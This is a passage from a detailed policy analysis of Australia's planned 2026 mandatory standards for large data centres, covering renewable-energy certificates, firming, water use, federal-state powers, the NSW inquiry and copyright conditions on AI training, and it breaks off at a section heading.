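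It is harder to decide what counts as new supply. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres*, the government wants new supply to come on top of the renewable projects already planned. The AEMC suggests a looser test. Any project that has not yet secured its finance would qualify, even if it already has support from the federal Capacity Investment Scheme, and the data centre would not have to prove that the project needed the data centre's money.

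Greenpeace alleges this weakness in the industry's current purchases. The Riverine Herald reports that the climate analyst Ketan Joshi, in a report for the group, found that the wind and solar projects behind operators' agreements were often close to completion and unlikely to have depended on those agreements. The AEMC's test would at least exclude projects that already have finance. But some of the rest would have gone ahead anyway, and a data centre that buys their output adds demand without adding supply. A strict test would be hard to apply because nobody can observe what an investor would have done without the contract. The AEMC's version is probably about as strict as a regulator could check at low cost, but the government should not describe everything that passes it as additional.

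### An example with an 80 megawatt centre

A data centre that draws 80 megawatts on average uses 700,800 megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. Under the AEMC's scheme, it would need 700,800 certificates a year to cover all its demand, or about 490,600 to cover 70 per cent.

How much solar or wind capacity the operator needs depends on the capacity factor, which is a generator's average output as a share of its maximum. This example uses round figures of 25 per cent for solar and 35 per cent for wind, but real figures vary with the site and the year. The operator would need 80 ÷ 0.25 = 320 megawatts of solar, or 80 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 229 megawatts of wind.

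The operator might need more capacity in practice. The AEMC cites an estimate by the Carbon Zero Initiative that 29 per cent of wind and solar capacity in regional New South Wales was wasted in 2025 because of congested lines, market conditions and losses along the way. If a solar farm lost that share of its output, the operator would need about 451 megawatts to deliver the same energy. This waste also helps explain why the AEMC wants to make it easier for data centres to connect beside existing wind and solar farms, where they could use power that would otherwise be lost.

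Even a perfect annual balance leaves the centre dependent on other generators for much of the time. At noon on a clear day, the 320 megawatt solar farm could produce four times what the centre needs, and the surplus would go to other customers. After sunset it produces nothing, but the centre still draws 80 megawatts. A wind farm has the same problem on a still night. Joshi argues in e-mc2.gr's *Datacentres demand huge amounts of electricity* that a centre can match its annual electricity use with renewable generation and still cause fossil fuel plants to run at those times. New renewables that only keep up with data centres' demand also do not replace any coal or gas, which he compares to "running harder just to stay in the same spot".

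Hourly matching would close this gap. The operator would have to show that its generators and batteries supplied 80 megawatt-hours in each of the year's 8,760 hours. If it relied on solar alone, a 14-hour winter night would take 1,120 megawatt-hours of storage, before battery losses. The operator would also need more than 320 megawatts of panels, because they produce less in winter and the centre's demand hardly falls. Three dark, windless days in a row would take 5,760 megawatt-hours of storage. Most operators would mix wind with solar and buy some controllable supply before they built batteries on that scale.

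The AEMC rejected hourly matching as too complex and costly, and warned that it would delay the whole policy. It proposed splitting the day into peak and off-peak periods, perhaps with a third period in between, and matching certificates to each. If the peak ran for six hours every evening, the example centre would need about 175,000 of its certificates from those hours. Midday solar would not qualify, so certificates from windy evenings would fetch a higher price. An operator with a battery on site could shift some of its demand out of the peak.

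This seems a sensible compromise, but it solves only part of the problem. The operator would still settle its account once a year, so a surplus from windy evenings in August could offset a shortfall on a still evening in June. The certificates would reward generation at useful times of day without guaranteeing power on any particular night.

### Firming and the threat of disconnection

The AEMC therefore wants to pair certificates with a second obligation. Before each period of one to three years, a new data centre would have to show the Australian Energy Regulator that "firm" contracts cover a set share of its expected demand. The regulator would score each contract by how reliably it supplies power when the grid is short. An ordinary agreement with a wind farm would score low, while an agreement to use someone else's battery would score higher. So would a cap, a financial contract that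 protects the buyer when wholesale prices rise above a fixed level. A cap generates no electricity, but its seller loses money in a shortage unless they have a power station or battery ready to run.

Some of this cover would have to come from new facilities. An operator could also meet part of the duty by installing a battery or agreeing to use less power when asked. The regulator might give little or no credit for emergency generators that never take part in the market. It could also give less credit for contracts with power stations in other states, because the transmission lines between states can reach capacity. Gas turbines would count unless ministers excluded them.

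An operator that failed the test would first get a chance to fix the shortfall. If it did not, it would face a civil penalty and go on a list of customers to be disconnected early in a power shortage. Hannam (2026), in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*, reported in late October that Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, had proposed these market rules. The threat of disconnection could matter more than a fine, because many centres aim to be available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows just over five minutes of downtime a year. Most have diesel or gas generators for emergencies, so the servers would probably keep running, but the operator would be relying on its last backup and its customers would know.

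### Efficiency and cutting demand

Efficiency is the vaguest of the duties. In August the federal government said operators should adopt measures to minimise energy demand and emissions, but no target has followed. Greater efficiency would make the other duties cheaper to meet, as each megawatt cut from a centre's average demand removes the need for 8,760 certificates a year. But an operator can also use the saved power to run more servers, so it could comply with a rule that measured only efficiency without reducing its total demand.

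The trade association Data Centres Australia objects that such rules fall on the companies that already invest in efficiency. According to IT Brief Australia, the association argues that governments can see how much energy commercial centres use, but little of what the server rooms inside ordinary businesses use. A 30 megawatt threshold would exempt nearly all of those rooms. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to protect the grid, since no single server room threatens it, but it could give a business a small reason to keep old equipment.

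The duty to cut demand has become more concrete, at least in New South Wales. The state proposes that connection agreements require centres to cut their grid power use by 25 per cent for up to two hours during an emergency. The 80 megawatt centre would have to cut 20 megawatts, or up to 40 megawatt-hours, which a modest battery could supply.

Data centres differ greatly in how easily they could cut their power use by switching off work. The AEMC found that a large technology company that owns both the building and the computers can postpone some jobs, such as training an AI model. A landlord that rents space to other firms does not control what their servers do. A bank or hospital network may have little it can safely interrupt. The AEMC therefore opposed a uniform requirement and preferred incentives, such as a faster connection for centres that agree to be flexible. Texas is stricter and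 requires new centres of 75 megawatts or more to accept cuts or switch to backup generation when the grid is under stress.

The July announcement was closer to the Texan approach, because it made cutting power mandatory. A rule like the one in New South Wales could satisfy both sides, because it calls for centres to draw less power from the grid but lets operators choose whether to pause work or use a battery. Planning permits could complicate this, since some limit how often a centre may run its backup generators.

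### Paying for the grid

Data Centres Australia says its members already pay all the costs of their connections, including substations and upstream transmission upgrades. If so, the duty to pay a "full share" would seem to matter mainly for the cost of shared lines. A new centre can use up spare capacity on lines that serve a whole region and force the network company to expand them sooner. Networks normally recover the cost of shared lines from all their customers, and governments are now trying to shift it to the data centres.

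Bowen has asked the AEMC to change how networks pay for shared expansions and what they charge large users for existing lines, according to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* puts the AEMC's standard process at six to twelve months, so the new charges could be settled before or soon after Parliament votes on the AI Standards. On 5 August, New South Wales introduced a bill on the same subject that would let the state depart from the national rules. The state also wants data centres on the high-voltage network to contribute to state programs, such as the one that pays for its new renewable energy zones.

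The connection agreement may become the main means of enforcement. Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, expect governments to make compliance a condition of signing one, and note that the transmission company in New South Wales has already done so for several of the proposed duties. This condition would be powerful before a centre opens, because no operator can do business without a connection. It would be less useful if the operator let a contract lapse after the centre was connected. Enforcement would then depend on the annual checks and penalties that the AEMC proposes.

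### The dispute over renewables

Until August, the federal government said data centres should run only on renewable energy. In May, energy ministers asked the AEMC how to make each centre invest in new renewables in its own state. Queensland and the Northern Territory objected to this and to the AEMC's proposals. David Janetzki, Queensland's treasurer and energy minister, said on 29 July that his state would not support "underdeveloped ideas that hand increased power to Canberra", Argus Media reported. Both governments own power stations, and the territory also hopes to attract data centres that use a lot of energy.

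Bowen maintained that the federal government could override states that refused, though Mansour and colleagues doubt that it clearly had the power. This was not tested, and at National Cabinet on 26 August the federal government accepted what Mansour and colleagues call a "more energy-agnostic approach", meaning that the standards would be less strict about the source of electricity. Queensland and the territory claimed victory, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) reported that the leaders had left important questions about energy sources unresolved.

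The September paper does not seem to have resolved them. The International Business Times reports that operators would have to underwrite enough new renewables to offset all their demand. *Massive loophole* (Hannam, 2026) reports that the paper cast doubt on the government's determination to power new centres with renewables and keep emissions down. Both could be right if underwriting renewables is the general rule and some suppliers can avoid it. Net Zero Compare, a minor outlet, describes exemptions that state-owned electricity companies could apply for, and adds that regulators would have to decide what evidence to demand.

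The wording matters because gas would make most of the other duties easier to meet. An 80 megawatt gas plant running all year would produce the same 701 gigawatt-hours as 320 megawatts of solar, and it could run on a still night. If the law required only new supply equal to demand, the operator could meet the first three duties with one plant. That plant might protect other customers from shortages, but it would not help the transition away from fossil fuels, which is the other reason the federal government gave for the rules.

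Federal ministers still prefer renewables, but they have never proposed doing without gas. Ayres, the industry minister, told Renew Economy that Australia needs a system "based on solar and wind backed by gas and backed by storage". That description fits a gas turbine that runs for a few hundred hours a year to cover calm weather, but not one that runs all year to supply a data centre. A bill could distinguish between them by limiting gas to firming.

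The Grattan Institute, a think tank, doubts that neutral wording will bring many fossil-fuelled data centres to the north. It argues that if such a boom has not happened there already, it is unlikely to unless the population shifts and data centres become willing to pay more for electricity. It worries more about New South Wales and Victoria, where wind and solar farms may not be built as fast as data centres. The argument is persuasive about Queensland and the territory, but fossil-fuelled data centres are a risk in other places too. PV Tech's *Greenpeace warns AI data centre rollout threatens to derail Australia's clean energy* reports that a company called Cloud Carrier has proposed a gas-fired power project for a data centre in the Southern Highlands of New South Wales. Greenpeace calculates that the project would cancel all the emissions cuts that the state expects for 2028. If neutral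 wording applied everywhere, it would also help projects like this one.

### How much power data centres might use

The blog EV Curve Futurist reports that the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid, forecasts that data centres in the National Electricity Market will use 34 terawatt-hours in 2035–36, up from about 5 in 2025–26. Their share of the grid's electricity would rise from roughly 3 per cent to 13 per cent. Climate Council's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right* also cites a seven-fold rise by 2036. The extra 29 terawatt-hours would equal the annual use of about 41 centres like the one in the example. On the same assumptions, matching it would take about 13 gigawatts of solar or 9.5 gigawatts of wind.

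In 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics, working for the operator, expected data centres to reach about 12 per cent of demand by 2040. The newer forecast has them reaching a similar share four or five years earlier. The United States Studies Centre's *Powering the cloud* projects 6 per cent by 2030.

All of these forecasts depend on how fast businesses adopt AI, how many announced projects go ahead, and how much more efficient the equipment becomes. Developers' applications are a poor guide to demand, because some projects never get built and the rest can take years to fill with servers. The AEMC calls forecasting "somewhat imprecise" and advises planners to work from the power they expect centres to use, which is less than the centres' capacity. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer duties that grow with a centre's actual consumption. Certificate duties do so automatically, but a network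 company has to build transmission lines years before anyone knows whether the demand will arrive.

### Would the rules protect household bills?

Data centres can raise bills by making networks build more lines, or by pushing up the wholesale price that retailers pay for electricity. The connection duty deals with the lines, and the supply and firming duties deal with the wholesale price. PV Tech reports that modelling by the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, the federal government's green investment fund, found that data centres could raise wholesale prices by 26 per cent in New South Wales and 23 per cent in Victoria by 2035 if no extra renewables and storage were built alongside them. The main cause would be heavier use of gas plants that run when demand is highest. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover networks and retailers' costs.

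The modelling supports the idea behind the rules, but it compares data centres that bring new supply with data centres that bring none. The actual rules may produce something in between. A centre might buy certificates from projects that would have gone ahead anyway, or match its annual electricity use with supply while still adding to demand on winter evenings. The firming duty is probably the best protection against high prices, because expensive gas plants run on those evenings.

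The other weakness is timing. Data centres take less time to build than wind and solar farms, so the AEMC suggested letting them use certificates from existing generators at first, or postpone part of their obligation. In *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later*, Williamson (2026) reports that allowing centres to open before they meet their renewables obligation could add $40 billion to power bills, and cites a call for the centres to carry that cost. A one-year delay would do much less damage than an open-ended one, so the legislation would need to set a firm end date. It could also charge operators for the effect on prices in the meantime, though that effect would be hard to calculate.

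Belinda Dennett, the chief executive of Data Centres Australia, said its members already met many of the March expectations voluntarily. In w.media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres*, the association says operators have invested $3.1 billion in energy infrastructure since 2020 and offset about 70 per cent of the sector's energy use, which it credits with 1.5 terawatt-hours of additional renewable generation. If the sector uses about 5 terawatt-hours, it offsets about 3.5, so less than half of the energy it offsets seems to come from additional generation, although the figures may cover different years.

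Operators also told the AEMC that a duty to invest directly in new power stations would slow construction and raise their costs significantly, especially for smaller centres. They warned that prescriptive rules could make Australia less attractive. In *From Principles to Power Points*, Clayton Utz lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) expect the duties to affect capital spending, running costs and timelines, and say that some companies may delay their final investment decisions.

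The AEMC replies that certificates let each operator find the cheapest way to comply, and that data centres kept investing under the Renewable Energy Target, an older scheme that works in a similar way. The industry also told it that the speed of approval, construction and connection matters most to investors. A government that offered faster connections in return for new supply might therefore lose few projects. Other countries are making similar demands, which weakens the threat to go elsewhere. Germany requires data centres to get half their power from unsubsidised renewables, rising to all of it from 2027. Ireland will require new centres to meet at least 80 per cent of their annual demand from renewables generated in the country, and will give them six years to comply.

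The duties would also apply to only some of the centres that affect prices. The AEMC recommends applying its obligations only to centres that connect after the law starts. On its indicative timetable, operators could begin handing over certificates about a year after the process starts, but firming checks would take two to three years. If the process starts when the bill reaches Parliament in early 2027, the full set of market duties would begin in 2029 or 2030. Mallesons expects network companies to impose similar conditions voluntarily before then. Where they do not, centres that connect before the rules start could add to demand for decades without having to pay for any new supply.

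## Water, location and the role of the states

A regulator can check most of the power duties by counting megawatt-hours. The remaining duties for large data centres cover water, location, consultation with local communities and skills, and several are still too vague to check. The states are also responsible for most of these subjects, so the federal government is planning rules for decisions it does not usually make.

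### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Many large centres remove this heat by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours. The 80 megawatt centre in the earlier example would produce 1,920 megawatt-hours of heat a day. If it relied on evaporation alone, it would lose about 2.8 million litres of water a day, or roughly 1,030 megalitres a year. It would need somewhat more water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind, but less in cool weather, when outside air can provide some of the cooling.

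Existing centres seem to use far less. According to the Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), 13 of the 15 centres served by Greater Western Water, a Melbourne utility, used a total of 33 megalitres over the past year, or about 2.5 each. The utility is now assessing 19 applications for a combined 19,714 megalitres a year, about 4 per cent of Melbourne's supply. The average applicant wants about 400 times as much water as the average existing centre uses. This comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the two centres missing from the first figure could be the largest users, and some applicants will ask for more than they need or never build. But the average request, 1,038 megalitres, is very close to what the 80 megawatt centre would evaporate, so it is plausible for a large new site.

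Sydney may face more pressure. Its water utility estimates that data centres could take 15 to 20 per cent of the city's supply by 2035, according to Smart Water Magazine. Utilities around the country have received requests for 5 to 40 million litres a day, according to industry figures cited by the magazine. A site using 40 million litres a day would take 14,600 megalitres a year, about three-quarters of what the 19 Melbourne applicants want in total.

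The harm a data centre does depends on more than the volume of water it uses. In *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply*, Hosseini (2026) rejects the viral claims about water use and argues that the effect depends on where companies build, what water they use and how they report their use. A centre that cools its servers with recycled water puts much less strain on a city than one that uses the same volume of drinking water.

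Operators can also avoid evaporation by using refrigeration and fans, but these need more electricity, especially on hot days. If the switch raised the 80 megawatt centre's demand by 5 per cent, the centre would use another 35,000 megawatt-hours a year, which the operator would have to offset under the power duties. The 5 per cent is illustrative, as the actual increase varies with the climate and the design. Many operators compromise with hybrid systems that can cool with or without evaporation. W.Media's *AI growth puts water and data centre planning to the test* reports that these are becoming more common, although AI's uneven workloads make them hard to tune.

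Saving water at a data centre may shift some of the water use to power stations, because coal and gas plants often evaporate water too. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that generating electricity for American data centres consumed about 800 billion litres in 2023, and puts the centres' direct use at roughly 64 to 72 billion litres a year. Australia's power stations differ from America's, so the ratio may not apply there. Still, a rule that counted only water used on site could reward an operator for moving its consumption to a coal plant. Wind and solar farms use almost no water, so the water duty would work best alongside a firm duty to add renewables.

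### Which duties a regulator could check

The federal government has not proposed a limit on water use. In March, the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) asked companies to use efficient cooling, choose non-drinking water where possible, prepare for drought and report their water use. In July, Albanese promised a legal obligation to be "as water efficient as possible". That wording gives operators no figure to meet and leaves open how much extra electricity is worth using to save a litre of water.

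W.Media's *NSW launches data centre consultation to manage energy, water impacts* reports that in March New South Wales suggested benchmarks for water usage effectiveness, the number of litres a centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. The 80 megawatt centre would score about 1.5 if it relied on evaporation and nearly all its power went to computers. A regulator could easily check this ratio, but an operator could meet the benchmark and still double the size of the site. A daily limit on drinking water use, with lower limits in dry regions, would protect supplies more directly.

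Either rule would need reliable data. An opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, *Legislation is needed to ensure we have data on AI's environmental impact*, proposes that utilities and regulators collect figures from each data centre and that the Australian Bureau of Statistics compile them by site, supply system and catchment. This would cost operators little, since they already pay for metered water.

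The duty to pay for water infrastructure is clearer, but states already impose much of it. Victoria requires large new users to fund the water infrastructure their projects need, and in New South Wales, developers pay the full cost of pipeline upgrades that directly benefit their sites. Who should pay for new supply is unsettled, because if many data centres together force a city to build a desalination plant, it is hard to attribute the need to any one of them.

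New South Wales wants its pricing regulator, the Independent Pricing and Regulatory Tribunal (IPART), to examine how data centres should pay for water. Under IPART's *Review of the water pricing framework for data centres*, operators should pay the upfront and ongoing costs of their water without placing an undue burden on other customers. The public sent 65 submissions on the scope of the review before consultation closed on 2 October. But according to IPART's *Draft Terms of Reference* (2026), work will begin only once the state government issues final terms, so the federal bill could easily arrive before IPART reaches its conclusions.

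Peak demand makes water harder to price. Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when households also use the most, so utilities have to build enough capacity for those days. A charge based only on annual use could undercharge a centre whose use peaks sharply in summer. W.Media's *NSW data centre water debate turns on who pays for peak demand* describes how IPART could settle the question by running the new review alongside its existing review of developer charges.

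The rules on location are the least developed. Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* describes them as controls to stop data centres from competing with new housing. But PM&C's September consultation paper lists requirements under headings for energy, water, costs, communities and skills, and has none for location. The government has not said which sites would be unsuitable, or whether a dry catchment would count against a site as much as a housing shortage.

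| Duty | What a regulator could check | What is still an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise water use | Litres used; litres per kilowatt-hour; share of drinking water | Being "as water efficient as possible" |
| Pay for water infrastructure | Payments for pipes and works that serve the site | A fair share of new city-wide supply |
| Build in suitable places | Nothing until governments publish criteria or maps | The "most appropriate locations" |
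| Consult communities | Notices, meetings, published documents and replies | "Meaningful" engagement |
| Support skills | Apprentices hired; money spent on training | A contribution to the skilled workforce |

Consultation is easy to record, but its quality is hard to judge because an operator could hold every required meeting and change nothing. Consultation also depends on officials. The Point's *Developer's legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* reports testimony to a Senate inquiry alleging that state planners did not consult important agencies about a planned data centre and gas plant after the developer threatened to go to court. If this is true, a consultation duty that applied only to the developer would not have prevented it.

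A skills requirement would be easier to enforce if the government set a number, such as apprentices per hundred construction workers. In March it asked for apprenticeships and secure, well-paid jobs but gave no target. Under the thresholds reported from the September paper, the heavier training and consultation duties would apply only to data centres above 100 megawatts and to the largest operators.

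### What the leaders agreed on 26 August

State and territory governments decide planning applications, oversee most water utilities and handle most environmental approvals. Victoria, for example, already limits noise from commercial sites, licenses backup generators and requires developers to have an approved heritage plan before starting work that disturbs land and could harm Aboriginal cultural heritage. It can also penalise companies that breach their planning permits. The federal government has no similar system for ordinary building sites, so it needs the states' help to enforce rules on location.

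The August statement from National Cabinet (2026), which all nine leaders approved, offers that help in general terms. The leaders agreed that large data centres have "material energy, water and land-use impacts that need to be managed". The federal government would work with the states on "consistent mandatory standards" for all three, and would legislate in early 2027. They also promised that the federal law would "complement, not duplicate, state and territory planning and approval processes".

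Mansour and colleagues call the leaders' statement a shared commitment by nine governments, and the first time all nine have committed to common mandatory standards. But the statement contains no figures, no deadline for the states and no duty on any state to change its laws. The leaders mention support for skills separately from the mandatory standards and do not mention community consultation. By contrast, the same statement lists specific changes to gun laws, and the leaders signed an updated agreement on them. The Grattan Institute thought the leaders had worded the section on data centres carefully enough for each of them to claim a win.

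On the same day, Queensland's Parliament passed a law that prevents certain data centres, along with some solar, wind and battery projects, from becoming "State strategic projects", as McCredie and Meurling (2026) explain in *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres*. Queensland has not banned data centres, and developers can still apply through other routes. But the state keeps control of the strategic project route, and a federal standard that only complements state processes would not reopen it to the excluded data centres.

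There is still a good argument for common rules. King says they would stop a state from taking the benefits of data centres, or avoiding the burdens, in ways that harm the rest of the country. Without common rules, a state with weak water rules could draw projects away from a stricter one. In November a federal parliamentary committee also called for national standards on energy and water while supporting more data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

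### One site, from purchase to connection

AirTrunk, a data centre company, has proposed a 540 megawatt centre on the site of a former aluminium smelter at Kurri Kurri, in the Hunter region of New South Wales, according to Smith (2026), in *Inquiry calls for moratorium on new AI data centre approvals*. A project like this, if it began once the AI Standards were law, would go through roughly these steps:

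1. A foreign investor may need federal approval to buy the land or the company. Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* notes that an approval normally lasts 12 months, which is too short for a project that takes several years.
2. The state planning department lists what the developer's environmental study must cover. New South Wales promises to do this within two months.
3. The developer writes the study, and the public comments on it.
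4. The department assesses the application. The state aims to take 75 days if the project addresses its guidelines.
5. The developer also needs federal environmental approval if the project is likely to have a significant impact on something that national law protects, such as a threatened species. This can overlap with the state's assessment.
6. The developer agrees terms with the water utility and the electricity network. For the grid connection, Corrs Chambers Westgarth reports that the state proposes an entry bond of $30,000 a megawatt and an upgrade fee of $200,000 a megawatt in the Sydney–Newcastle–Wollongong area. For 540 megawatts, that would be $16.2 million and $108 million. The fee would be half as much outside that area.
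7. The developer shows that it meets the AI Standards, probably before it signs the grid connection agreement.

The last step is new, and the August agreement does not remove any of the others. Mansour and colleagues conclude that developers will have to comply with the federal standards as well as obtain the usual state approvals. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of a faster process. Sparke Helmore, a law firm, says the government intends to speed up approvals and compliance checks, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) describes the framework as a way to streamline approvals that now differ between jurisdictions. Identical rules would help a company that builds in several states, but a company with one site would have an extra set of requirements to meet.

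The two sets of rules already overlap. One of the six principles in the NSW Government's *Data Centres* (2026) is to "Impose no net cost to consumers and communities", and PM&C uses almost the same words for one of its proposed requirements. Both governments also want data centres to use resources efficiently and support skills. A developer could have to prove the same facts to both governments.

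The bill could avoid this by letting a state's assessment count as proof of federal compliance, or by having states drop rules that the federal law replaces. New South Wales has said some of its requirements may lapse once national reforms make them unnecessary. Doing the federal check before the state's decision would also avoid one source of delay. Otherwise, a state could approve a centre with evaporative cooling and a federal official could then decide that it uses too much water. The developer might have to switch to fans and refrigeration, which can be noisier and take up more space, and ask the state to amend the planning approval.

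In the meantime, the federal government can speed up only its own decisions. It offers priority to projects that match its March expectations. At Kurri Kurri, that priority would help with a federal environmental approval, but not with the state's.

### Could Canberra override a state?

Rintoul reports in *'It's on me'* that in early August Energy Minister Bowen threatened to override any state that ran a "race to the bottom" on the renewables rules. ESD News' *Bowen takes on Liberal states over data centre rules* names the targets as Queensland and the Northern Territory.

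His best legal argument rests on section 51(xx) of the Constitution, which lets the federal Parliament make laws about foreign corporations and Australian trading or financial corporations. Nearly all large data centres belong to such companies. In the 2006 *Work Choices* case, the High Court voted five to two to uphold a national workplace law that relied mainly on this power and displaced state laws. A law that banned companies from running large data centres unless they met water and power standards would have a similar basis.

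The federal Parliament could also use other powers. Its power over external affairs might support emissions rules that implement a climate treaty. In 1983 the High Court relied largely on that power when it let the federal government stop a dam that Tasmania had authorised. Parliament could also tax data centres that failed to comply. The Northern Territory is the least able to resist federal rules, because section 122 of the Constitution lets the federal Parliament legislate for a territory on any subject.

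Like Mansour and colleagues, The Next Web's *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* questions whether an override would work. It predicts a court challenge if a federal law directly regulates state energy markets, and quotes Dan Tehan, the opposition's energy spokesman, asking how Bowen would "nationalise" the rules and suggesting that he might try the corporations power. The two dissenting judges in *Work Choices*, Michael Kirby and Ian Callinan, warned that the majority's broad reading of that power would upset the balance between federal and state governments.

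The federal government's power to impose these duties probably depends on whom the law binds. It has a strong case for putting duties on companies, even in a state that objects, but a weaker one for making state officials enforce them, because the High Court has long protected the states' ability to function as governments. The electricity market adds another difficulty because its rules rest on laws the states passed in cooperation.

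Parliament may also be able to replace state planning approval for data centres. Federal law already lets telephone companies install some equipment without state approval. Doing the same for data centres might speed up approvals, but it would break the promise to complement state processes and remove neighbours' main chance to object.

### The New South Wales inquiry

An upper house committee spent most of 2026 investigating how well the state's planning system handles data centres. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) lists the committee's seven members as three from Labor, two Liberals, one independent and the chair, Abigail Boyd of the Greens. The committee received 143 submissions, held five hearings and made 26 recommendations in its report of 5 November.

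Smith reports that the inquiry called for a moratorium on new approvals, but the committee voted against one. EconoTimes' *NSW Panel Urges Water-Cost Reform, Drops Two Moratorium Proposals* (2026) reports that members voted 6–1 to remove a proposal for a state moratorium and 6–1 to remove one asking National Cabinet for a national pause. Boyd cast the only vote to keep each proposal and then called for a moratorium in her foreword, which probably explains the confusion.

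The remaining recommendations are still demanding. The committee wants developers to pay the efficient cost of supplying their water, including any infrastructure it requires. It wants planners to consider the combined effect of nearby centres, because assessing projects one at a time can miss the cumulative strain. It also wants data centres to match their electricity use with renewables every hour, which the AEMC had rejected as too costly and complex.

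The committee found that commercial decisions and existing infrastructure had largely determined where data centres were built, with little coordinated planning by the state. It also noted that the 75-day target may not cover the full approval process. Boyd complained that projects were winning approval too quickly and without enough consultation. Faster approvals could make this problem worse unless residents receive better information earlier.

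The committee wants a public register of every proposed and approved data centre, listing its expected water and electricity use and its compliance with state guidelines. Residents could then see how much a new project would add to the demand from nearby centres, and the federal government could use the same figures to enforce its own reporting duty. The state government must respond by 5 February 2027 but does not have to accept any of the recommendations.

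## Conditions for training AI models in Australia, including copyright

The duties on power, water and communities would apply to a large data centre whatever its computers do. In the same September paper, PM&C proposes separate conditions for training AI models, the work the government most wants to attract. A developer that met all these conditions would still need permission to copy the books, songs and articles in its training data, a requirement that has probably caused the most bitter dispute over the plan.

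### Why the government wants training in Australia

Albanese said in July that Australia could be "much more than a data warehouse for AI products made overseas". He wanted the country to have a stake in how companies make AI, because a nation that always depends on someone else will always be vulnerable. PM&C suggests that Australia's Five Eyes membership could also make it an "infrastructure partner" for its neighbours. By September the government's cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026).

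This reasoning is partly sound. Australian law applies to the people and buildings involved in a training run in Australia, so officials could insist on protection against theft and on early access for testing. Local engineers would also gain experience that is hard to get outside a few foreign companies. But a finished model is a set of files, and its owner can copy it to another country within hours. When the US government restricted Mythos in June, Australia had a problem because an American company owned the model and had to comply. Training Mythos in Queensland would not have changed that, and an American order might have overridden even a contract guaranteeing Australia access.

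Training is also easier to move than other AI work. Companies have some reason to run models near their users, because people notice when a chatbot responds slowly. Users aren't waiting for responses during training, so developers can do it wherever the power, chips and laws suit them best. This weakens Albanese's argument that AI companies need Australian land, at least for training, the activity he most wants.

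### What companies would have to offer

PM&C groups the training conditions under three aims:

- benefits for Australia's security and safety
- investment in local capability, skills, research and innovation
- support for writers, musicians, artists, journalists and other creative and media workers

The security conditions could cover theft and government testing, though the safety duties announced in November may make some of them redundant. The research conditions would be easy to check if the government set a quantity. For example, a developer could reserve 1 per cent of a 100 megawatt data centre for universities, which would be enough to run several hundred advanced chips. A general promise to invest in innovation would be nearly impossible to enforce.

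PM&C's wording on creators is weaker than Albanese's. The department wants companies to "support" creative workers, which a developer could do by paying into a fund without asking artists for permission. Albanese had promised artists control over whether companies use their work and at what price.

It is unclear whether a company would need government permission to train a model. PM&C says the standards would "speed up approvals and streamline compliance". This suggests a developer would agree to the conditions when it sought approval for a project, then show that it was meeting them. That would be less demanding than a permit for each training run, but officials might know little about the models a company trained at the site years later. A data centre could also open to run models and later switch to training them, often with the same chips, so the bill would need to specify whether the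 switch triggers the conditions. It would also need a threshold, because a hospital that adjusts a small model using its own records is training AI too.

Copyright owners, not the government, give permission to copy their works. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water, communities, skills and thresholds as consultation topics, but not copyright, which Attorney-General Michelle Rowland is handling separately. A company could therefore get approval for a training centre and still be unable to lawfully train models there on most of the data it wants.

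### Why training involves copying

To train a language model, a developer downloads and stores an enormous amount of text. The developer then removes duplicates and unwanted material, converts the rest into numbers and feeds these to the model in batches. Several of these steps involve copying the text, even if the developer deletes all the copies afterwards. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in the text.

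It is harder to say whether the finished weights also contain copies. A model does not store its training data as a collection of complete works, but it can sometimes reproduce passages. Two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. In a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London held that an image model from Stability AI was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Getty has won permission to appeal the London ruling.

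Under Australia's Copyright Act 1968, anyone who copies all or a substantial part of a protected work in Australia needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas. The main exceptions, called fair dealing, cover listed purposes such as research or study, criticism, news reporting and satire. A company that copies entire works to build a commercial product might struggle to argue that training is research. Dundas Lawyers tre
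 data mining for AI as prohibited without a licence.

American law has a broader exception called fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The company later agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the case.

The Australian rule also covers foreign works, because treaties oblige Australia to protect an American novel much as it protects a local one. A developer that trains in Australia therefore needs permission to copy nearly any recent book, song or article, even if it uses only foreign works.

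Copyright law is also territorial, meaning each country's law governs the copying done there. Training the same model can therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

| What the company does | Does Australian law require the owners' permission? |
|---|---|
| Downloads works and trains in Australia | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Collects works overseas, then trains on them in Australia | Yes, because loading the data onto Australian servers makes new copies |
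| Trains overseas and serves Australians from overseas | Generally no; the law of the country where it made the copies applies |
| Trains overseas and runs the finished model in Australia | Unsettled; it depends partly on whether the model contains copies |

### What the government has ruled out

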